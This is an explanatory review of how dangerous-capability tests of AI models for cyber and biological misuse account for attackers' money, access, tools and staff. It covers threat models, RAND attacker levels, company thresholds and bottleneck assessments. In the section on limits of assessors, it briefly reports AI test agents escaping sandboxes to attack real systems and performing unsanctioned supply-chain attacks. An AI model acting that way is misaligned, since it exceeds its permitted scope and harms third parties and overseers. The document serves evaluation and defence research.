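# Accounting for the resources real attackers bring when testing AI for dangerous capabilities

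## What real attackers have that a test environment lacks

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on new models, and two of the main subjects are cyberattacks and biological attacks. Most tests take place in closed environments, where the model has none of the money, stolen passwords, rented servers, laboratories or colleagues that a real attacker may have. A real attacker also faces obstacles that the test may leave out, such as a security team that responds to alarms. Such differences are part of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, calls an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment tests and the real world.

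### Tests, sandboxes and uplift

The simplest cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model solves by recovering a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used both to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. Biology tests run from written questions and troubleshooting exercises to trials in which people do laboratory work.

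A high score on any of these does not by itself establish a danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on the other obstacles to causing that harm.

Cyber tests take place in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real systems. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines the term more broadly, to include robots and supervised field trials, as a controlled, instrumented environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. It describes any such environment by eight components: the system under test, the model of its surroundings, the boundary, the inputs and disturbances that the experimenter controls, the monitors,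 the means of intervening, the preserved evidence and the residual risk. Residual risk includes conditions that the experiment did not represent, so it covers the resources that real attackers have and the test lacks.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, the hardest range that AISI had built by December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, single sign-on and automated protection on its machines. The model under test had one virtual machine with network access, no credentials for the company's systems and no human partner. Its objective was to take administrative control of the research section.

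Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the AI model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people working with search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign that the model has created a new capability, which deserves the closest scrutiny.

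Both numbers in the ratio depend on who the people are and what they already have. CSIS describes expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, access, staff and tools as rungs on a ladder, and a criminal group, a trained scientist and a state each start with different rungs in place. The same model can therefore barely help a novice but still supply the one resource a well-equipped laboratory lacked.

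### Complementary assets

Economists who study innovation call these other rungs complementary assets. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, Teece asked why firms that invent something often fail to profit from it. One of his cases is the CAT scanner, an X-ray machine that produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British firm EMI developed it and brought it to the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market lead within six years, and by the eighth it had left the business to companies that came later. Part of Teece's explanation is that technical know-how earns money only in combination with other capabilities, such as marketing, competitive manufacturing and after-sales support.

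Teece sorts complementary assets by how closely they fit the invention. Generic assets, such as a factory that can make running shoes, serve many purposes and are nearly always available to anyone in the industry. A specialized asset depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on it, while a cospecialized asset and the innovation depend on each other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it did. Teece argues that where the core technology is easy to copy, commercial success depends on the terms of access to these assets. Attackers using a widely available AI model are in a roughly similar position.

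An attacker's complementary assets are whatever an attack needs besides the AI model: tools and exploits, infrastructure, data and access, money, facilities and skilled people. Evaluators usually call these "resources" or "prerequisites" rather than using Teece's term. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses the closest term, "AI-complementing capabilities", for the non-AI inputs without which some misuses are not feasible. For example, someone with a design for a toxin must still be able to produce and distribute the toxin to cause harm, and AI-written propaganda needs social media accounts that look authentic.

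In cyber the main kinds are these:

- **Tools and exploits:** attack software, code that takes advantage of known flaws, and the scaffolding (the program around a model that lets it run commands and act on the results).
- **Infrastructure:** the servers, domain names and accounts from which an operation runs.
- **Data and access:** stolen credentials, knowledge of the target and a first foothold in its network. Test designers often give this one away. The attack chains in the ranges that AISI used in early 2026 begin at the point of initial network access.
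- **Staff:** people who steer the model, correct it and handle the parts of the operation that it cannot.

In biology, attackers need more physical resources, including facilities and materials, and suppliers may screen orders for the materials. They also need practical skill. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey; Teece observes that such knowledge is hard to pass on unless someone who has it can demonstrate it. Attackers also have to acquire and use all of this without drawing attention. CSIS reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. The experiment required expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

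### Errors in both directions

A test understates risk when a real attacker would supply something the model lacked during the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in one common class. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the original 5% largely reflected the tools around the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound.

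They also guessed, with much uncertainty, that later models would depend less on special tooling. That seems to be happening. On Zero Energy, the successful models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Missing software may therefore distort tests of the strongest models less than it did in 2024, but a model cannot make up for a missing stolen password or human accomplice by writing software.

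The opposite error arises when a test removes an obstacle that the attacker would still face. Language models write convincing phishing emails, and several studies have measured how convincing they are. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a programme that gave away domain names. If losing this infrastructure cut attacks so sharply, writing the emails was probably not what held attackers back, and a test that scores only the emails exaggerates what a model contributes. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may simply have been slow to take up the new tools.

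Two separate biology studies show a similar contrast. In one that CSIS reports, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did multi-stage work in a real laboratory, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed it. We would expect this pattern if materials and hands-on technique hold novices back more than a lack of written instructions, although the tasks were different and a null result does not prove that there was no effect.

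A single assessment can both overstate and understate what a real attacker could do with a model. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But the range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its ability with the industrial systems went largely untested. An attacker who already had access to those systems would have started past the point where the model stopped. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed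 both ranges.

Zero Energy was AISI's attempt at a harder target. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and the two OpenAI models of the title solved it in every completed run. That is strong evidence of capability, and it still has gaps on both sides. Zorz lists several things that made the task easier than a real intrusion:

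- No security staff watched the network, and nobody, human or AI, responded to incidents.
- AISI had switched off one Windows protection that worked badly inside the simulation.
- The software patches dated from before September 2026.
- A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not describe the versions that the public can use. Other limits of the test could make the results understate the risk. Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. These errors in opposite directions may not cancel out.

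### Why assessors cannot supply everything

Giving the model everything a real attacker would have is difficult, partly for legal reasons. Anderljung and Hazell note that much of the export-control regime connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts prohibited chemicals and their precursors, and does not focus on information about toxicity or production. An assessor is therefore much freer to question a model about a chemical weapon than to make one. Breaking into a company's real network without its consent is also a crime in most countries, even if the purpose is to test a model.

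Safety sets a stricter limit on how realistic a test can be. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend proxy tasks, harmless exercises that call on similar abilities, because directly testing harmful tasks raises clear ethical and security concerns. They concede that results on a proxy do not always predict results on the real task. Containment can also fail, and test agents have attacked real systems outside their sandboxes. After those incidents, AISI ran one evaluation with no live systems. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes this evaluation, in which language models simulated the whole environment. Such a test shows what a model attempts, but it is weaker evidence of whether the attempt would work. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories, and that testers should not try to do so after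 the recent containment failures.

Realistic test environments also take a lot of time and outside help to build. According to the Russian news report *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026), Zero Energy took five months to build. AISI had help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the finished network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Experiments with people are slow as well. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a large study of harmful uplift takes months to plan, run and analyze, while models advance from week to week.

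Secrecy is the remaining obstacle, even for an assessor with unlimited funds. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test that finds no dangerous uses shows a model is safe from misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding such uses. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, and they have some advantages of their own, such as access to versions of a model without safety training. But they may well fall short of a state, and they cannot tell by how much, because the extent of a state's capabilities is classified. CSIS wants developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions that would enable misuse, so outsiders may also never see exactly what a test supplied.

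A test will always lack some of a real attacker's resources, so an assessor has to decide which ones matter. The assessor starts with a threat model, a description of who attacks, with what resources, by what steps and to what effect. The assessor uses it to look for bottlenecks, the steps hard or expensive enough to limit whether, or how often, the attack succeeds. Some of the resources an attacker would use at those steps can be included safely, and the assessor adds them to the test. Trials then measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Estimating real-world risk from the results takes further evidence and considerable expert judgement. The last step is to check whether the assessment supports its conclusions.

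## Specifying the attacker and what they already hold

A threat model begins with the attacker. Before running any test, the assessor writes down who the attacker is, whether a person or a group, and what they already have without the AI model. If this description is vague, the measured uplift is hard to interpret, however carefully the assessor runs the test.

### The parts of a threat model

Many AI developers have published a frontier AI framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies. They usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer has committed to adding safeguards.

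The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, lists seven components of a cyber threat model in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company starts from an established account of how cyberattacks unfold, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and states its assumptions. It uses past cases such as the NotPetya attack to help identify the worst outcomes, and writes scenarios that specify the attacker, software flaws, techniques, stages of the attack and estimated impact. It then works out at which stages AI help would matter most and consults industry data on how real intruders operate. Finally, it links each threat to particular tests of the AI model and revises the threat model as new evidence comes in.

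Complementary assets belong in the statement of assumptions. The Forum wants the statement to cover the prerequisites of a successful attack, "including necessary tools, skills, and resources". It should also cover the range of attackers, from novices to advanced persistent threats (skilled groups, often working for states, that can stay inside a network for years). The Forum offers no scale for rating these prerequisites or attackers, so two companies can follow its advice and describe their attackers in very different detail.

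The description of the attacker also determines how hard the assessor should try to draw out the model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic dropped some fixed testing rules, such as using 1% of compute for this purpose. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testers instead had to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. To follow that rule, testers must first decide who the adversaries are and what resources they have.

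### RAND's five levels

In 2024, the US research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting a model's learned parameters from theft. It ranks attackers on five levels of operational capacity (OC), which combine funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Each budget is an upper limit for one operation.

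| Level | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with much less of everything else but significant access |
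| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades, and state resources |

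The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, and the kind of resource changes too. An OC2 attacker still works alone but has more skill, time and money, and some infrastructure. An OC3 attacker has a team. At OC4 the team includes people who recruit informants or carry out physical operations, and it is backed by a state. RAND examined 38 ways of stealing model weights, and eight of them are probably feasible only at OC4 or OC5.

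The OC levels classify operations, so one organization can run attacks at several levels. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it runs untargeted or low-priority attacks. The top cyber states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. An organization's identity alone therefore doesn't determine how much it would spend on a particular attack.

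RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies, and some of the simplifications matter when assessors use the levels to design tests or, as later modellers have done, to estimate risk. OC3 groups criminal syndicates with insiders because defending against them takes a similar investment. But a syndicate has servers and staff but no inside access, while an insider has little besides access, so a tester cannot tell from the label "OC3" which resources to supply. The budgets can also mislead, because states reuse the tools they build. RAND warns that a further attack therefore costs them much less than developing the capability did. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do.

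Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without computing power, data and engineers might struggle to use a stolen AI technique but could sell it to someone who has them.

### The attackers in companies' cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum also collected its members' cyber thresholds as of February 2026, five of which are compared below. A zero-day is a software flaw its maker does not yet know about.

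| Company | Attacker | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber operations | Give material help, beyond public research and tools, with finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Microsoft | High: low-to-medium skilled. Critical: low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | High: help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: help a low-skilled actor exploit major flaws, or enable an expert one to use novel strategies against hardened targets |
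| Meta | None named | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically; find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; enable widespread economic damage through scams |
| OpenAI | None named | High: remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Critical: exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
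| Anthropic | None named | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks |

Anthropic's entry is out of date. The company rewrote its policy eleven days after the date on the Forum's report, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Anthropic now assesses cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts model capabilities into tiers. It published that framework in response to a transparency law. OpenAI's wording comes from the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It forbids the release of a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and for a Critical model it requires safeguards during development as well. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Amazon, Microsoft and Meta entries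 may also have changed since February.

Amazon and Microsoft describe their attackers almost entirely by skill. Only Microsoft mentions the attacker's resources, with the word "well-resourced", and no entry gives a budget, a number of people or any infrastructure. Amazon's threshold therefore does not distinguish between an attacker with $1,000 and a few days (OC1) and an equally skilled one with $10,000, several weeks and some servers (OC2). Meta and OpenAI describe the target instead, with terms such as "best-practice-protected" and "hardened", although the Forum finds little agreement on what counts as best practice.

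### Attacks without people, and help for people

These omissions matter less for thresholds that concern autonomous attacks. OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI later said it could not rule out for one of its models, covers attacks "without human intervention". An attacker with such a model hardly needs staff. The Forum notes that the expertise and availability of operators limit human-assisted attacks, while an autonomous system could work continuously against many targets. An assessor can reasonably test the model alone for this kind of threshold, as AISI did on Zero Energy.

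Testing should also account for the attacker's other assets. OpenAI's wording refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so the test should include tools. Stolen credentials or a foothold in the network could also make an attack easier. Money may matter less than it used to, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy cost only about a sixth of the OC1 budget. An amateur could afford that, but would also need a way around the safeguards that AISI had disabled.

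A threshold for help to a low-skilled actor depends much more on what the actor already holds, because those resources affect what the actor can do both with and without AI. Amazon's phrase about public research and tools specifies part of this comparison but leaves out time, money and infrastructure. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reports in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that companies often ask whether tests measure added risk or merely show that AI can do something that was already possible with a Google search.

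Thresholds that require full autonomy could miss dangerous models, since a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it can replace them. In *Offense at Scale*, the security firm Irregular argues that a model can change the economics of an attack by speeding up the steps that need specialists, even while a person directs the operation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's High threshold, objecting that it requires "automating". But the threshold's wording is a little broader, since it covers removing bottlenecks to scaling operations, "including by" automation, which arguably leaves room for assisted attacks.

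### The attackers in biological thresholds

Biological thresholds often start from a novice as well. Painter gives the classic example of a model that can guide a novice through developing a biological weapon. The first of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's current policy is close to this. It concerns known types of weapon and individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. It covers obtaining and deploying a weapon but does not mention money, laboratories or materials, all of which we would expect to matter.

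The second threshold, for novel weapons, describes the attacker far more fully. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The team lacks a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for that specialist from the design of the agent to its deployment. Anthropic also specifies the baseline, giving as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An assessor can work out from this which people a matching test should include and which expert it should leave out, but the description does not cover facilities.

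Anthropic's choice of attacker has changed. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. It now says it focuses on teams realistic for real-world threat actors. In May 2026 it revised the novel-weapons threshold to track the threat more closely.

### Novices or experts

Most frameworks focus on novices. The Forum finds that cyber thresholds mainly address lowered barriers for low-skilled actors and generally leave out skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception.

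Critics in the biosecurity debate think the emphasis on novices is wrong. Experts know what to ask a model and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from a new model capability before novices do. By the time an untrained person succeeds with AI help, experts may have had the same help for years, so a threshold based on novices would give a late warning. The critics also cite past attacks. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. The critics worry most about attackers who have some training but lack a particular piece of knowledge, equipment or technique.

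The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. One defender of the novice focus illustrates this with an invented rate. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while its 200,000 biology PhDs would include an average of 0.2. RAND's method allows for the same effect, since a small chance of success in each operation adds up over many attempts. The critics answer that an expert's attempt would do more damage on average, and that measuring experts still gives earlier warning.

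The Forum also puts skilled groups second because they may gain less from the tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason is plausible for an attacker who already has every specialist they need, but much less so for one who is missing only one, the case Anthropic's second threshold describes.

In cybersecurity, the number of capable attackers matters because of what Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion, mostly because the few people capable of one have more valuable targets. If models make expert work easier, that protection weakens, whether because novices can now do it or because experts can pursue more targets at once. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses less concern about misuse, at least of models that the developer can withdraw, because small-scale misuse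 will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. Such early discovery seems more likely with many amateurs than with state groups, which according to RAND mostly operate for years before anyone discovers them.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a threshold for experts gives early warning and one for novices tracks how many people could attack. Anthropic's biological thresholds cover both, which seems better, though it requires describing each attacker separately and probably running separate tests. In cyber, the distinction between experts and novices may be fading. When a model can attack alone, as on Zero Energy, the skill of whoever launches it probably matters less than their access and budget. In biology, trained people still have hands-on skills that untrained people lack.

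### Signs of a poor specification

The most common fault in the published thresholds is that they give an attacker's skill level but not their resources. An assessor told only that the attacker is "low-skilled" has to guess at their money, time, infrastructure and access, and two assessors can guess differently and reach different results for the same model. Naming no attacker is easier to defend if the threshold concerns fully autonomous attacks, but someone still has to decide which tools and access the model starts with. Some labels, such as OC3, cover attackers with different assets, so an assessor who uses one also needs to specify which attacker they mean.

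Undefined words cause similar trouble. Companies qualify uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must then judge for themselves how much is too much, which makes companies hard to compare. A missing baseline is harder to notice. Each new model soon becomes one of the ordinary tools people already have. Unless the specification fixes a date or a set of tools, as Anthropic's reference to 2023 does, the measured uplift can shrink from one model to the next while the attacker's total ability keeps growing.

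A specification can also describe the attacker well but omit the target's defenses. When RAND's experts scored what each level of attacker could do, they generally assumed the target was an average technology company with only widely available security. Those scores would be too high for a better-defended target.

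## Finding the steps that resources hold back

After describing the attacker, the assessor divides the attack into stages and identifies what makes each one hard. A model may supply missing knowledge by explaining a technique or writing code, but advice alone does not provide servers, stolen passwords, laboratory space or trusted colleagues. An assessor who confuses a lack of knowledge with a lack of resources may test a model on a step that was not an obstacle for attackers.

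For cyberattacks a common starting point is the cyberattack chain, an outline of a typical intrusion from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages:

- **Reconnaissance:** learning about the target.
- **Weaponization:** preparing the malicious software or other means of attack.
- **Delivery:** getting it to the target.
- **Exploitation:** using a flaw to make it run.
- **Installation:** gaining a lasting presence on the target's machines.
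- **Command and control:** communicating with those machines.
- **Actions on objectives:** stealing data, destroying systems or whatever else the attacker came to do.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can now support attackers at several steps of this chain. But a model can help with a step without making attackers much more likely to get through it. The target's defenses may matter more than knowledge or resources. For example, experts who took part in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) thought that an intruder's movement through a network depends mainly on how the target built the network, and much less on the intruder's skill.

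### Bottleneck assessments and the alternatives

A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has the capabilities that experts believe would remove a bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of laboratory skill. If experts think novices can't make biological weapons because they lack it, testers check whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures.

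If an attack requires a skill that neither the attacker nor the model has, it fails however good the model is at everything else, so one such missing skill can be enough to show that the risk is low. But a model that clears every bottleneck on the list doesn't necessarily pose a high risk, because the attacker may still lack money, materials or access. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats such a result as a reason for precautionary safeguards or further testing.

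Developers can use a relative assessment for models that are clearly behind the best ones. They compare the new model's scores with those of an earlier model that they have already judged safe to release. If the new model is weaker across the board, or about as strong and protected by the same safeguards, they can infer that it is acceptable too. This method is quicker because developers don't have to work out what an attacker needs, but any mistake about attackers' resources in the earlier judgement carries over to the new model.

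Threat simulation is the most realistic of the three designs and the most expensive. Testers run a large part of an attack scenario from beginning to end, in a safe form, and may compare people who have the model with people who do not. They need not assume in advance which steps are the bottlenecks, but the trial itself can remove some bottlenecks, so testers may miss steps where a lack of resources would hold back a real attacker. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the organizers of a rigorous biology trial give participants a defined goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

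In principle, a developer moves from relative assessment to bottleneck assessment to threat simulation as its models get stronger, although in practice the three often overlap. Simulations can also help set the pass mark for bottleneck assessments, which is otherwise difficult to choose. A common pass mark is the performance of human experts. If a novice with the model does much worse than a specialist with a PhD, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that help below expert level would not add an unacceptable risk.

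Bottleneck assessments can also fail because experts pick the wrong step. Experts agree that coming up with ideas for new biological threats is one bottleneck, but a model that is bad at it might still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. A model may also fail a test with today's tools and pass it with next year's, or an attacker may combine two models that each supply what the other lacks.

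Another limit is that testers examine the model, so they learn only about bottlenecks that a model might remove. Obstacles involving complementary assets, such as servers or laboratory space, have to be identified from the threat model instead, and they count only if the attacker it describes does not already have those assets. Servers, for example, are not an obstacle for a criminal syndicate with its own infrastructure.

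### Google DeepMind's framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), is one of the most detailed published attempts to find bottlenecks in cyberattacks. Some stages of an attack have traditionally taken so much time, expertise and infrastructure that only well-resourced groups could manage them. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI is that it greatly reduces the resources those stages require. They propose to track this as economists track inflation, by repeatedly estimating the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks.

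**Choosing the attacks.** The team analyzed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with databases of past incidents. It settled on seven types:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

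It prioritized attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. For the last criterion, it focused on stages where ingenuity, time or specialized skill had been the obstacle. This is a sensible way to find where AI might matter, but it biases the selection against attacks that depend mostly on money or access. The records of AI use are also limited, because they show where attackers asked for help, and people often ask for help with things they could have done anyway.

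The team drew up a list of candidate bottlenecks using incident data from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Some are mainly problems of knowledge, such as discovering a flaw that nobody else has noticed. Others involve resources, such as generating enough traffic for a denial-of-service attack, or position, such as getting between the two parties in a man-in-the-middle attack.

To check the list, the team asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the resources needed for 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage operation. The experts imagined a colleague of median skill repeating each attack without AI. For every stage, they estimated the days of work and direct spending on things such as hardware and infrastructure, giving ranges and stating their confidence. For seven of the attacks, two experts each made estimates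 and then compared their reasoning. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented on them. The team converted working time into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
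| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Preparing the attack and studying the target stand out, and both involve a lot of work that language models do well. The large cost of actions on objectives comes almost entirely from SolarWinds. Without that case, the average cost falls to $16,500 and the share to 11%.

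These figures are useful, but they rest on one or two people's estimates for each attack. The 10% cut-off is also low, since seven equally costly stages would each account for about 14% of the total cost and all count as bottlenecks. And the imagined attacker is a Google security professional. For a group without such a person, finding one might be harder than any stage in the table.

A more serious problem is that the published averages combine labour and purchases. The experts estimated them separately, but the table does not show how much of weaponization's 36% is programmers' time, which a model might replace, and how much is equipment, which it cannot. Some assets have no obvious price, such as an insider or the intercepted communications that RAND credits to state attackers. A cheap stage that depends on luck or access could also stop more attacks than an expensive one.

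For each bottleneck, the framework calls for a test of how far AI reduces the resources an attacker needs. The test can measure the time taken, the success rate, the expertise the user still needs and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets. The team obtained 50 unpublished challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs, which involved finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. Each challenge came with a goal, details of the environment and instructions for the tools, so the model did not have to obtain these itself.

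**Combining the results.** The last stage is meant to produce a "cost differential score", an overall measure of how much cheaper the model makes attacks. The 2025 results were mostly success rates, which make it hard to tell how much an attacker would save. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands for each. That score is now only of historical interest because later models have completed the whole of Zero Energy, but the pattern of results may still be relevant. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at staying hidden and avoiding attribution but only about 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws, and Rodriguez and colleagues observed that most existing tests concentrated on exploitation.

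More than a year later, evidence about bottlenecks in cyberattacks was still scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and threat intelligence products that describe attacks in different ways. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, lists the analysis of capability bottlenecks as a research project. It also proposes a shared dataset of past operations that would record the attackers' capabilities and constraints in a consistent form.

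### The case against testing capability alone

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, whose phishing example appeared earlier, think the field has often measured the wrong things. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard, and the score helps estimate frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works. Frequency also depends on whether the model cuts attackers' costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defenses, since these give them more reason to adopt it. The consequences depend on who adopts the model, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and whether it enables people to attack who could not before.

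A supply of free domain names seems to have mattered more to phishing than the writing of the emails did. AI-written phishing emails seem to meet most of the conditions for adoption, since they are cheap, need little skill and may get past spam filters. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda also note that the number of attacks stayed roughly level after the drop in 2023, while chatbots spread. Testing a model's prose would not have shown that phishing depended on a resource as mundane as free domain names.

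Slow adoption by criminals could still explain this, since the counts they used ended in the third quarter of 2024. They also suggest that researchers may have tested the wrong task. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers deliberately make their emails implausible so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. If so, better prose would help them little, and researchers should test whether a model can help select victims.

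The evidence also relies heavily on the timing of a single event. It concerns the number of attacks, and better emails could make each attack more profitable without increasing that number. We think it is, at most, a good reason to doubt that writing was the main constraint in 2023.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda find a precedent in image recognition. A paper first posted in 2013 showed that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could fool a neural network. More than 7,700 of the works citing it are about such attacks on image classifiers, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which a criminal used this mathematical method to cause harm in a deployed system. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

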